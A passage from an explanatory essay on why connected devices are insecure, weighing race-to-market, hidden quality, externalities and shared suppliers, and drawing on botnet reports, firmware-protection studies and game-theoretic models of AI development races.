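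A change of method may explain part of the rise. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small requests to public servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers' much larger replies go to the victim. This takes far fewer hijacked devices than a botnet flood. Cloudflare's report on the first half of the year (2026) described a shift from botnet floods towards reflection attacks, with one type growing by 580% in the second quarter. That type had almost vanished by the third quarter. If many of the 805 attacks used reflection, the March operation could have weakened the botnets even as the total rose. This is only a possibility, because Cloudflare did not break the 805 down by method. A separate 21-country operation against services that sell attacks also took place in this period.

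Other accounts disagree about what happened next. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reported in September that attacks might be getting rarer but more intense, roughly the opposite of what Cloudflare saw that quarter. In June, the Russian technology outlet CNews ran a headline saying that the operation had not improved matters in Russia, though the article was tagged with the name of StormWall, another seller of protection.

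Mirai's code is still in heavy use. In August 2026 alone, Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classed as Mirai, about a fifth of the network attack traffic it blocked that quarter. The longest of these attacks lasted more than two days.

### Why neither buyer nor seller fixes it

Schneier's explanation, written a few months after the Dyn attack, still fits most of this history. Buyers of video recorders cared only about price and features, so a maker that spent more on security would have to charge more for something its customers did not ask for. Schneier compared the result to "invisible pollution" and concluded that only government could correct it, since neither the buyer nor the seller wanted it corrected.

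The victims have good reason to want the problem fixed, but they can't easily make anyone pay for the damage. If someone who lost $1 million to Kimwolf tried to recover it equally from the owners of 2 million devices, each would owe 50 cents. The victim would first have to find all the owners, in many countries, and most wouldn't know their devices had been involved. Suing the maker is more practical in principle, but a botnet contains many makers' products, and it is hard to show which maker's devices did the damage.

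Schneier offered no survey to support his judgement that buyers don't care. Some owners do act when warned, as users of the Japanese checking service did, but few buyers ever receive a warning. One reason, which Schneier described, is that US copyright law let makers threaten researchers who exposed flaws in their products. He thought makers were more likely to leave devices insecure if nobody would notice.

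### When the owner is harmed too

An insecure device can harm its owner as well as third parties. An intruder can watch a family through its own camera. In 2016, researchers showed that they could lock a smart thermostat with ransomware, malicious software that demands payment to restore a device. Residential proxies also put owners at risk. In *Google Disrupts NetNut Residential Proxy Network Spanning 2 Million Home Devices* (2026), The Hacker News warned that if a stranger commits a crime through a household's connection, the blame falls on the household's address.

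If the externality fully explained poor security, devices should be clearly more secure wherever their owners bear the harm. Phones and computers, Schneier's examples of better security, fit this prediction because they hold their owners' messages and bank details. But the companies behind them also have far more money to spend on security, which may matter as much as who bears the harm.

In 2015 Chrysler recalled 1.4 million cars to fix a software vulnerability, a much larger response than any camera maker's after Mirai. The recall is a better example of repair than of prevention, because Chrysler had already sold the cars with the flaw. It also doesn't show what carmakers would have done for their customers' sake alone, because cars come under a safety regulator and cameras did not.

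In November 2016, a new version of Mirai attacked routers and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, the German phone company, whose own paying customers lost service. The company could update its routers automatically and patched them quickly. Infections in several other European networks also dropped back within about two weeks. Yet between September and February, the number of infected devices also fell by 98.5% at Telefónica Colombia, even though the victims of those devices were mostly elsewhere. In the Mirai study, Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that some internet providers took action, which might have meant blocking traffic or quarantining infected customers. So harm to a company's own customers may speed up a response, but it wasn't necessary for one.

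Several cases go against the prediction. Researchers found serious vulnerabilities in St. Jude Medical's heart implants, although an attack on one could kill its owner. Some medical systems could not take security patches because changing the software would have invalidated their government approval. Cameras and recorders were among the devices that Mirai infected most, even though people buy security cameras to feel safer and a hijacked one can expose the inside of their home.

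The TV boxes of 2026 are the worst example. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), Google and other investigators concluded that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong had deliberately put malware on more than 1.3 million boxes. Google accused it of selling access to criminals, who used the boxes for advertising fraud and rented out their owners' internet connections. Here the maker profited from the weakness at its own customers' expense, rather than merely ignoring harm to others.

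Google requires makers of Android devices to pass security tests, but Videostrong found a way to load the malware just after the owner switched the box on for the first time. Google has since closed that gap, cut ties with Videostrong and taken legal action against the domains and servers that controlled the boxes. A related brand, MECOOL, which Synthient found to carry the same malware, became popular after a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers endorsed it in 2023. Its buyers had a personal stake in whether the box was secure but no practical way to tell in a shop. This problem of hidden quality exists alongside the externality.

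Security therefore seems to have been better in some markets where owners bore the harm, but not reliably. Phones, cars and cameras also differ in price, profit and regulation, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who bears the harm. A fairer test would compare products that cost about the same and differ mainly in the risk to their owners, such as indoor baby monitors and outdoor cameras from the same makers.

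## What a race is, and when it lowers safety

A device maker with no rivals can still profit from neglecting security, because strangers bear most of the harm. Anyone who blames insecure products on a race therefore has to explain what the race adds. Its effect depends on the kind of rivalry and on who bears the losses when a product fails.

### Competition, races and arms races

In ordinary competition, a company that arrives late can still do well by offering something better or cheaper. A bakery, for example, gains little from opening a week before its rival. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, define a technological race as a competition to develop a technology in which the first company gets the largest reward. The three, all then affiliated with OpenAI, thought AI development might be a perpetual race, in which companies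 keep trying to stay ahead of one another with no finishing line.

In a race to the bottom, each company lowers safety because the others do, though all would prefer that none did. Suppose two companies each plan six months of testing. One cuts its testing to four months to launch first, and the other does the same, so neither gains a lead and both products are less tested. A price war traps companies in much the same way, but it benefits the public because customers pay less.

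Companies that never cared about safety are not in a race to the bottom, however low their standards. One test is whether they would welcome a safety rule that applies to all of them. Companies in a race to the bottom have a reason to want one, because it would protect each of them from being undercut. Makers that neglect security only because the harm falls on third parties would spend money complying and gain nothing. The test is imperfect, because a large company may support a rule just to burden its smaller rivals.

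In an arms race, states build up weapons because each fears the other's. They have no customers to please, and coming second can mean defeat. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives an example. Building nuclear weapons costs a country 1 unit, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from its rival. If only one country builds, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. Each country does better by building, whether or not the other builds, yet both would be better off if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

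*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) distinguishes stockpiling existing weapons from racing to develop a new technology. Stockpiling mainly risks war and wasted money, whereas developing a new technology can itself cause a disaster, as when anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk.

Politicians often describe AI as an arms race. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth said that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins", according to Lawfare, a website about national security law. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that an AI arms race exists, but warns that belief in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing. Camera makers did not fear for their countries' survival, so their record is evidence about commercial rivalry but only weak evidence about rivalry between states.

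### Four conditions

A company in a race gains most from cutting safety work when being early to market is profitable, that work takes time, buyers don't reward safety, and the company doesn't bear the full loss from a failure. Each condition is a matter of degree, and the pressure to cut safety work weakens if any of them is missing.

A company that moves first may lock in customers and hire scarce experts, but Askell and colleagues point out that a later one can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied biologists who work out the shapes of proteins, a field with objective measures of quality, and compared scientists who cared a great deal about being first with others who cared less. It also used facts available before each project began to predict how many citations the project would receive. Projects at the 90th percentile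 of predicted citations attracted more competition and finished over two months sooner than those at the 10th, but their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among federally funded groups that had the job of mapping a wide variety of proteins and cared less about publishing first. Promising proteins might be harder to work on, but difficulty alone would not explain this difference.

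If a safe design takes no longer to build, being in a hurry gives a company no reason to skip it. This is nearly true of giving each camera its own password. The factory has to load a different password and print a different label for each one, which costs a little money but should hardly delay the launch. An update system takes longer because engineers have to design, build and test it. A rush to market therefore explains missing updates better than universal passwords.

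Buyers can also make rushing unprofitable if they know how secure a product is. Suppose a router maker would sell 20,000 extra units by skipping its security tests and launching a month early. If a published security rating then put off 30,000 buyers, the maker would lose 10,000 sales overall. Without the rating, it would keep the 20,000 extra sales. Askell and colleagues expected buyers of AI to have little information about safety, since even developers struggle to measure how safe their systems are.

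The last condition fails if the company has to pay for all the harm it causes. In the earlier camera example, separate passwords cost $200,000 and prevented $5.05 million of damage. A maker liable for all of that damage would add the passwords even if doing so delayed the launch and cost another $1 million in profit. But a company can't pay out more than it owns. Askell and colleagues note that companies may therefore give too little weight to the most catastrophic failures.

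A company may also bear part of the loss without any lawsuit, because the disaster would reach it too. The forum post works out when this is enough to change the game. Call the value of winning W, the harm from disaster D, and the chance of disaster q. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds while the other holds back can expect

(1 − q) × W − q × D

This is negative once q exceeds W / (W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. When q is below the threshold, the race is a prisoner's dilemma like the nuclear example. When q is above it, neither side wants to build alone, so restraint can last as long as each trusts the other to hold back.

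*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result for two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. When the shared risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, they hold back to let safety research catch up. In between, either pattern can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

### The Armstrong model

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013), presents an early model of AI races in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Later work often builds on this model. *AI & Society* published a version of the paper in 2016.

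Each team has a capability c, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum µ. The team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The maximum µ sets how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. If µ is 10, a team can't close most gaps in capability by dropping its precautions. If µ is well below 1, dropping precautions matters more than capability.

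Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. So a team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is es and the total gain is ε × es/µ. The cost is a slightly higher risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which is ε × 1/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

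es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams take full precautions.

For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, s = 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. If both teams took full precautions, each would still win half the time, with no disasters. They lose half the value of the technology and neither gains an advantage, which is what happens in a race to the bottom.

With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%. In the formula, more teams add danger because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory riskier, while reducing safety improves its chances by as much as before. Lower enmity reduces the danger because teams mind losing less. With two teams and e = 0.5, s rises to 1 and the risk falls to zero.

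### Information about rivals

If every team knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ, the second team would have to set its safety just below s − Δ to overtake, where s is the leader's safety. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team gives up if these are equal, which happens at s = Δ/e. A long lead therefore lets the leader be careful, but a leader who is barely ahead must drop almost all precautions to stay there.

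In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams take more care because they expect to win anyway. The formulas for the three versions give these risks of disaster at µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

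Every race in the table is more dangerous when teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, than when they know nobody's. If teams already know their own, learning their rivals' makes no difference at full enmity and reduces the danger at half enmity. But when capability matters more, learning about rivals can increase the danger. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 0% if teams know nobody's capabilities, 33% if they know only their own, and 42% if they know everyone's.

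Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger either. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, when each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck, so that the highest score does not always win. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead is nearly certain to decide the race. Rivals cut safety when they learn that they are close, and feel less pressure to do so when they learn that they are far apart. Albert Einstein, for example, later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

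Secrecy can also make restraint harder to keep up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can temporarily hide its progress has more reason to abandon restraint, because it can build a longer lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. AI companies watch each other's releases and adjust their plans, so Armstrong's 2013 result is a weak argument for keeping them uninformed about one another.

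Later work supports the result about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. When there are more firms, they devote a larger share to speed. Above a critical number, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms might sincerely support common rules out of self-interest.

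The Armstrong model also shows a limit to the fourth condition. It contains no buyers or bystanders, and a team that causes a disaster loses everything it was competing for. The team still cuts safety if it would lose nearly as much by being beaten. Making a company bear the losses from its failures may therefore not stop it from cutting safety if it thinks losing the race would ruin it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the contest for the prize and the harm to others as distinct parts of the incentive to race.

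These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for a real industry. The 2013 model shows what would follow if precautions slowed a team down. It assumes that trade-off, so it can't be evidence that real companies face it.

### Why drug companies don't race to the bottom

Drug companies are evidence that racing doesn't always ruin safety. Reaching the market early is worth a great deal to them, and testing a drug takes years. Askell and colleagues asked why races to the bottom on product safety are not everywhere in industries like this one. They thought the most plausible answer was that established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. Regulation (including self-regulation), liability and market forces together raise the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept.

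Liability, reputation and regulation act on different conditions. Liability makes a company pay when a drug injures people. Doctors and patients avoid drugs with a bad reputation, so buyers reward safety to some extent. Regulation goes further. A company can't get to market sooner by skipping trials, because the regulator won't let it sell the drug without them. Drug companies still race to market, but they have to complete the trials first.

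Askell and colleagues offer this explanation but do not test it. In a footnote, they say that building a strong lead may not be the best strategy in such races, or that some unidentified factor may make a race to the bottom unattractive. If the explanation is right, device makers lacked most of what restrains drug companies. Mirai's victims had no practical way to make device makers pay, buyers could not see the flaws, and no regulator had to approve a camera before it went on sale. The drug industry also suggests that a race becomes much less dangerous when rules and liability are strong, even if the companies compete just as hard.

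### An experiment with paired strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race, with each person acting as a company competing for technological supremacy. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Against a safe rival, it paid 2.4 units, compared with 1 for Safe, and against an unsafe rival, it paid 2, compared with 0.6. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

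Only the winner risked a setback, which meant losing all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

The researchers registered two hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time.

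The rules of the game may help explain why the higher maximum risk made so little difference. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once takes a narrow lead and wins 110.4 units, and the chance of losing them is only a ninth of the maximum risk. Choosing Unsafe once therefore has an expected payoff of about 103 units in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group, both well above the 59 units from a tie.

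After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. The coefficient was about 0.6, which means the odds were about 1.8 times as high. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that would raise the chance to about 65%.

This is suggestive, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers had preregistered a type of analysis that allows for some pairs being more aggressive than others throughout. In that analysis, the coefficient was only 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance, so part of the larger figure may reflect differences between pairs. The researchers also warn against reading the coefficients as cause and effect.

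The evidence on falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, a longer lead was instead associated with slightly more unsafe play.

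A game like this can show that people who aren't especially inclined to take risks may still respond to a rival's risky move. It can't show that competition made them less safe, because every participant had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group that played alone or had no prize for finishing first. The experiment also left out harm to outsiders, which is central to the case of connected devices.

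Companies differ from the participants in ways that could push the result in either direction. A participant risked a few pounds and would never meet the other player again. A company has customers, lawyers and a reputation, which give it reasons for caution, but it may also have billions of dollars at stake and investors who expect it to lead. The type of player seems to matter too. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played the same game and followed more extreme strategies than people did.

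Hill and Stein's work is better evidence about professionals, since they studied people doing their own jobs. In a survey experiment, they randomly varied how competitive working researchers believed a project to be. Those who believed it was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. In the protein data, other teams later recovered most of the quality lost to racing, but usually only by running a whole new experiment, at about $120,000 for a typical structure. Doing the work carefully the first time would have cost less, much as it does with security debt. Unlike an insecure device, though, a poor protein structure can't be used to attack anyone before it's corrected, and scientists can publish a better version without finding and replacing every copy of the old one.

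## Did competition cause the insecurity of connected devices?

Makers of cameras and routers competed hard and neglected security, but competition may not have caused the neglect. Buyers can't tell how secure a device is, and much of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Margins are thin, and many brands build on the same suppliers' software. Some makers know little about software, and some sellers are beyond the reach of the courts. Any of these conditions could have led to much the same devices without a rush to market. To tell the possible causes apart, we have to look for cases where they would have different effects.

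### Shipping first and fixing later

The economic case for the race explanation predates most connected devices. *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, describes three features of software markets. A product often becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. The first copy may cost millions to make, while further copies cost almost nothing. Users who have built their work around one product find it expensive to switch. These features tend to leave one company dominant, so entering the market early is worth a great deal.

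Anderson's main example was Microsoft Windows, which had little security in its early versions. Developers wrote programs for the system they expected to win, and those programs attracted users. Strict security would have made the developers' work harder and driven some of them away. Anderson therefore thought the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was perfectly rational. An Economist article excerpted in OODA Loop's *Why everything is hackable* (2017) likewise said that "time spent trying to write secure code is time not spent adding customers".

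Arora, Caulkins and Telang modeled this formally in *Sell First, Fix Later* (2003). Writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand customers or a million receive it, so a company in a large market gains by releasing a product early with more bugs and patching it later. In the model, a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. With two companies, the one with the more valuable product releases it earlier than a monopolist would and with more bugs at first, but also spends more on patches.

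Cameras fit this account poorly. A camera doesn't become more useful when the neighbours own the same model, and its owner can easily buy another brand next time. Smart-home hubs that work only with their own brand's locks and bulbs are closer to Anderson's case. The strategy also depends on fixing the product later, which many device makers couldn't do. If makers were following this strategy, their firmware should start out weak and improve with each update.

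### Security that buyers cannot see

Hidden quality is a property that buyers can't judge before they buy a product, and sometimes not afterwards. Anderson explained its effect with the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market. The market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, called lemons, worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't, so they offer the average value, $2,000. No one will sell a good car at that price. Once buyers notice that only lemons are for sale, the price falls to $1,000.

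The same thing can happen to routers even if nobody is in a hurry. Suppose a secure router costs $70 to make and is worth $90 to a buyer who knows it is secure, while an insecure one costs $50 and is worth $60. If buyers could tell them apart, the secure router would earn its maker up to $20 and the insecure one up to $10. If they can't, and half the routers are secure, they will pay $75. The secure router now earns its maker $5 and the insecure one $25. As makers switch to insecure routers, the price falls towards $60, and anyone still making secure ones loses $10 on each.

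Owners notice when a used car breaks down, but a hijacked router usually keeps working, so a maker with bad security may never get a bad reputation. A reader who commented on Schneier's *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices* (2019) had found a flaw in a router and persuaded its maker to fix it. The maker never published the fix, so the reader believed that nobody else had it. Even this reader did not know how to tell which of two routers in a shop was more secure.

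If hidden quality is a cause, companies should improve security when someone makes it visible, even if the number of rivals stays the same. Ordinary software provides some evidence for this. *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* links immediate public disclosure of a flaw to a patch almost 29 days sooner. But attackers also learn about the flaw from disclosure, so companies may have patched faster because the danger had grown rather than because customers were watching.

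Informing buyers would not remove the externality, because they would still have little reason to protect strangers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who thought a computer user might happily spend $100 on protection from viruses but not $1 to stop the computer from being used to attack Amazon.

### What each explanation predicts

Anderson's evidence from cash machines suggests that who pays for a failure affects security independently of competition. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Banking differed between these countries in other ways,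 but a race to market is unlikely to explain the difference in fraud.

Shared suppliers are a less familiar explanation. A company that sells router chips usually supplies working software with them, called reference software, which the router brand adapts. Another commenter on Schneier's post, who had written such software for network equipment, recalled that some customers changed little more than the user interface. If the reference software is weak, every brand that uses it inherits the weakness.

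A third commenter described sellers beyond the law's reach, companies that design a product, have it manufactured, deliver it to a retailer and then cease to exist, leaving nobody to sue or to write updates. These are blog comments, so they show that such arrangements are plausible but not how common they are.

| Cause | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Race to market | Security is worst in products launched when a rival is close, and later updates make up some of the loss |
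| Hidden quality | Makers improve the security that buyers can see, and neglect the rest until someone publishes it |
| Externality | Makers protect owners but not strangers, even when buyers are well informed |
| Thin margins | Dearer products are safer, and makers skip expensive protections but include cheap ones |
| Shared suppliers | Competing brands have identical weaknesses and improve together when the supplier does |
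| Lack of software skill | Makers leave out even free, quick protections, and experienced software companies do better at the same price |
| No accountable seller | Established brands within reach of the courts do better than anonymous ones |

### The firmware study

The Cyber Independent Testing Lab (CITL), a small non-profit organisation, produced some of the best evidence for testing these predictions. In 2019 it published an analysis of 4,956 firmware versions for 1,294 products from 22 makers, including Asus, D-Link, Linksys and Ubiquiti. The versions dated from March 2003 to January 2019. CITL downloaded them from the makers' websites, unpacked them and examined 3,333,411 binaries, which are program files a processor can run.

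CITL checked for protections that make flaws, especially buffer overflows, harder to exploit, rather than for the flaws themselves. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside room for. The extra data spills into neighbouring memory and can overwrite the return address, which determines where the processor continues when it finishes a task. The attacker can then redirect the processor to their own code.

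Three of the protections interrupt this attack at different points. A stack guard places a secret random number beside the return address and stops the program if the number has changed. A non-executable stack prevents the processor from running code that an attacker has placed in that part of memory. Address randomisation moves parts of the program to different places in memory each time it starts, so the attacker doesn't know where to send the processor. Programmers can usually turn these on with settings in the compiler, the tool that converts their code into binaries.

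No maker showed a positive trend over the period, and updates were more likely on average to remove protections than to add them. The security news site Decipher reported that a 2017 update to a Ubiquiti wireless access point removed address randomisation altogether and cut the share of its binaries with stack guards from about 70% to almost none. Boing Boing's *Assessing the security of devices by measuring how many difficult things* (2019) said that every maker's practices had worsened. That goes further than CITL's finding, which allows for makers whose practices stayed the same.

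Yu, Del Nin and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with a larger collection in *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996*. They gathered 18,020 firmware images from 38 sources, could unpack 10,685 of them, and compared about 3 million binaries with those in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system for ordinary computers. Co-author Sarah Zatko was also CITL's chief scientist, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

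| Protection | Debian | Connected devices |
|---|---|---|
| Stack guard | 85.3% | 29.7% |
| Address randomisation | 94.0% | 11.6% |
| Non-executable stack | 99.7% | 76.2% |

Even 29.7% overstates the typical maker's use of stack guards. Two makers of network storage, QNAP and Synology, supplied more than half of the binaries and used stack guards far more than most makers did. Without those two makers, the figure is 3.28%.

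The larger study only partly supports the claim that updates make security worse, and it mostly found no change. Yu and colleagues followed 699 products through several firmware versions. The share of binaries with stack guards fell in 121 products, rose in 83 and stayed the same in the rest. But among the roughly 279,000 individual binaries they followed, more gained a stack guard (438) than lost one (284), and more than 99% did not change.

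Either way, the result counts against the idea that makers shipped early and planned to fix their products later. Even when they prepared and published updates, they didn't add the protections.

These measurements don't cover universal passwords, which were all Mirai needed to infect its first few hundred thousand devices. A commenter on Schneier's post, who had worked at a company with one employee devoted to these settings, pointed out that CITL would have measured only that person's success. A maker could also score badly because it had written its software in a language that prevents buffer overflows, and the commenter thought some of these makers might have done so. CITL's results are therefore better evidence of makers' habits than of overall security.

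### Whether lack of time explains it

CITL's researchers offered two different explanations. In conclusions quoted by Boing Boing, they wrote that many of these cheap, high-volume products get "the minimal amount of development time". But in Computerworld's *IoT vendors ignore basic security best practices, research finds* (2019), Zatko said that turning on the settings takes a couple of hours, or "one day tops". She called the omission "benign neglect" because it hadn't occurred to anyone that turning them on was their job.

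If Zatko's estimate is right, a race explains very little of the insecurity. Launching a day earlier rarely helps a maker much, and a maker that couldn't spare the day before launch could add the settings in the next update. Engineers at some companies might have already moved on to the next product and its deadline, but it is hard to believe that none of the 22 makers could find enough spare days in up to fifteen years to show an improvement.

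But the estimate is probably too low for some older products. The same commenter who criticised the measurements gave several reasons why turning on the settings might take more work. The chip supplier's compiler may not offer them, or old code may stop working when they are on. Some suppliers provide only finished binaries, which the maker can't recompile. Changing a supplier's code may also mean testing all of it again. The work could then take weeks, and a deadline would matter.

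The protections also slow a device down. When Yu and colleagues turned on five of them together on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, test programs ran 10.9% slower and took up 17.3% more storage. This overhead could matter on a router with a weak processor and very little memory. But a non-executable stack added no measurable overhead, and about a quarter of device binaries still lacked it.

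Much of that gap had a technical cause. Many routers use MIPS processors, and until 2016 Linux on MIPS needed to run some code from the stack. Even a maker in no hurry would have had this problem.

Parker Thompson, CITL's lead engineer, suggested to Decipher that a protection might disappear when a team adds a new software library, finds that it won't compile with the protection turned on, and turns the protection off. Such a team seems to be in a hurry, but it also seems to lack a routine check that would have caught the change before release. Microsoft has deadlines and competitors too, yet Thompson noted that Windows would have almost complete coverage.

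### Shared suppliers

CITL found more than 3,700 identical binaries in products from two or more makers. Yu and colleagues found 11,232 such binaries, which generally had even fewer protections than the rest. Makers also reused binaries across their own firmware. On average, only 8.9% of a maker's binaries were unique, so each distinct file appeared in about eleven firmware images.

Old tools spread the problem further. Buildroot, a free program that assembles a complete Linux system for a device, didn't fully support stack guards until 2013, eight years after the standard compiler added them. Makers then used versions of Buildroot that were five years old on average. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was also more than five years old on average when makers built it into their firmware.

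Reusing old software saves time, which suits a company in a race, but it also saves money and appeals to cautious engineers, who know the old version works. Yu and colleagues thought reliability was a likely reason makers kept old kernels, but they did not ask the makers.

The few improvements came largely from upstream software. Almost no device binaries had non-executable stacks before 2010, but nearly all did by 2021. The researchers attribute this to newer kernels, including the 2016 fix for MIPS. Forescout's *Rough Around the Edges*, a security company's report on routers for industrial and other connected equipment, also links newer components to better protections. As the supplier explanation predicts, makers that showed little sign of trying to improve security still improved it when they took newer software from someone else.

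TomatoShibby is a hobbyist project that provides free replacement firmware for home routers, so its developer had no product launch to rush. Only 0.1% of its binaries had stack guards, a smaller share than in Netgear's firmware. But the developer was adapting existing router software, so inherited weaknesses may well explain the result.

But makers that rely on suppliers still have a choice. AVM, a German maker of home routers, used stack guards in 81.5% of its binaries and address randomisation in 90.8%. Netgear used stack guards in 2.2% and Linksys in 0.5%. The AVM figures come from only 22 firmware images, but they show that a company selling to households in a competitive market could come close to the standard of an ordinary computer. Netgear and Linksys are both based in California, so distance from American courts can't explain their results.

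### Does competition speed up patches?

Researchers have studied competition and security more directly in ordinary software, where they can measure how long a company takes to patch a flaw, but their results conflict.

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared companies whose products shared the same flaw and found that competition led to faster patches. An earlier version of the work, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimated that competition brought patches forward by 52 days on average. It attributed this to customers, who could compare how quickly rival companies dealt with the same problem and punish the slow ones.

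The study also found a separate effect that doesn't depend on customers and sped up patches by about 24 days. When one company patches a shared flaw, attackers can study the patch and learn how to exploit the other products that have it, so even companies in unrelated markets have a reason to hurry. Larger sales were also associated with faster patching, by about 2.5 days for every 10% more sales.

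Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, studied one market, web browsers, from 2007 to 2016. In the 586 cases covered, browser companies took an average of 100 days to patch a flaw after learning of it. After controlling for the type and severity of the flaw, the age of the browser, the company and the general trend over time, Jo found that a company released its patch about 5 days sooner when it had one fewer competitor.

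Companies with more than 40% or 50% of the market patched more slowly and benefited less from having fewer rivals, although only one of Jo's two statistical methods found these differences significant. The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), uses data from 2009 to 2018 and reaches the same general conclusion.

Internet Explorer accounts for 441 of the 586 cases, so the 2017 result is largely about Microsoft. The number of browsers in the market varied only between four and eight. Jo also found that patches came about 50 days sooner when the flaw became public within the usual deadline, which looks much larger than the effect of competition. But at least one of the research programmes that supplied the data published flaws once they were patched, so quick patches could have led to early disclosure rather than resulted from it.

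The two sets of results may not conflict. Arora and colleagues studied many kinds of software in cases where customers could compare companies on the same flaw. Jo counted competitors in one market, whether or not they had the flaw. Competition may improve security mainly when customers can see which company is slower to fix a flaw.

Neither result tests premise 2 directly, because both concern repairs made after a product is released, whereas the race explanation is mainly about what companies leave out before release. Browser companies also have large engineering teams and a way to update every user, which few camera makers have.

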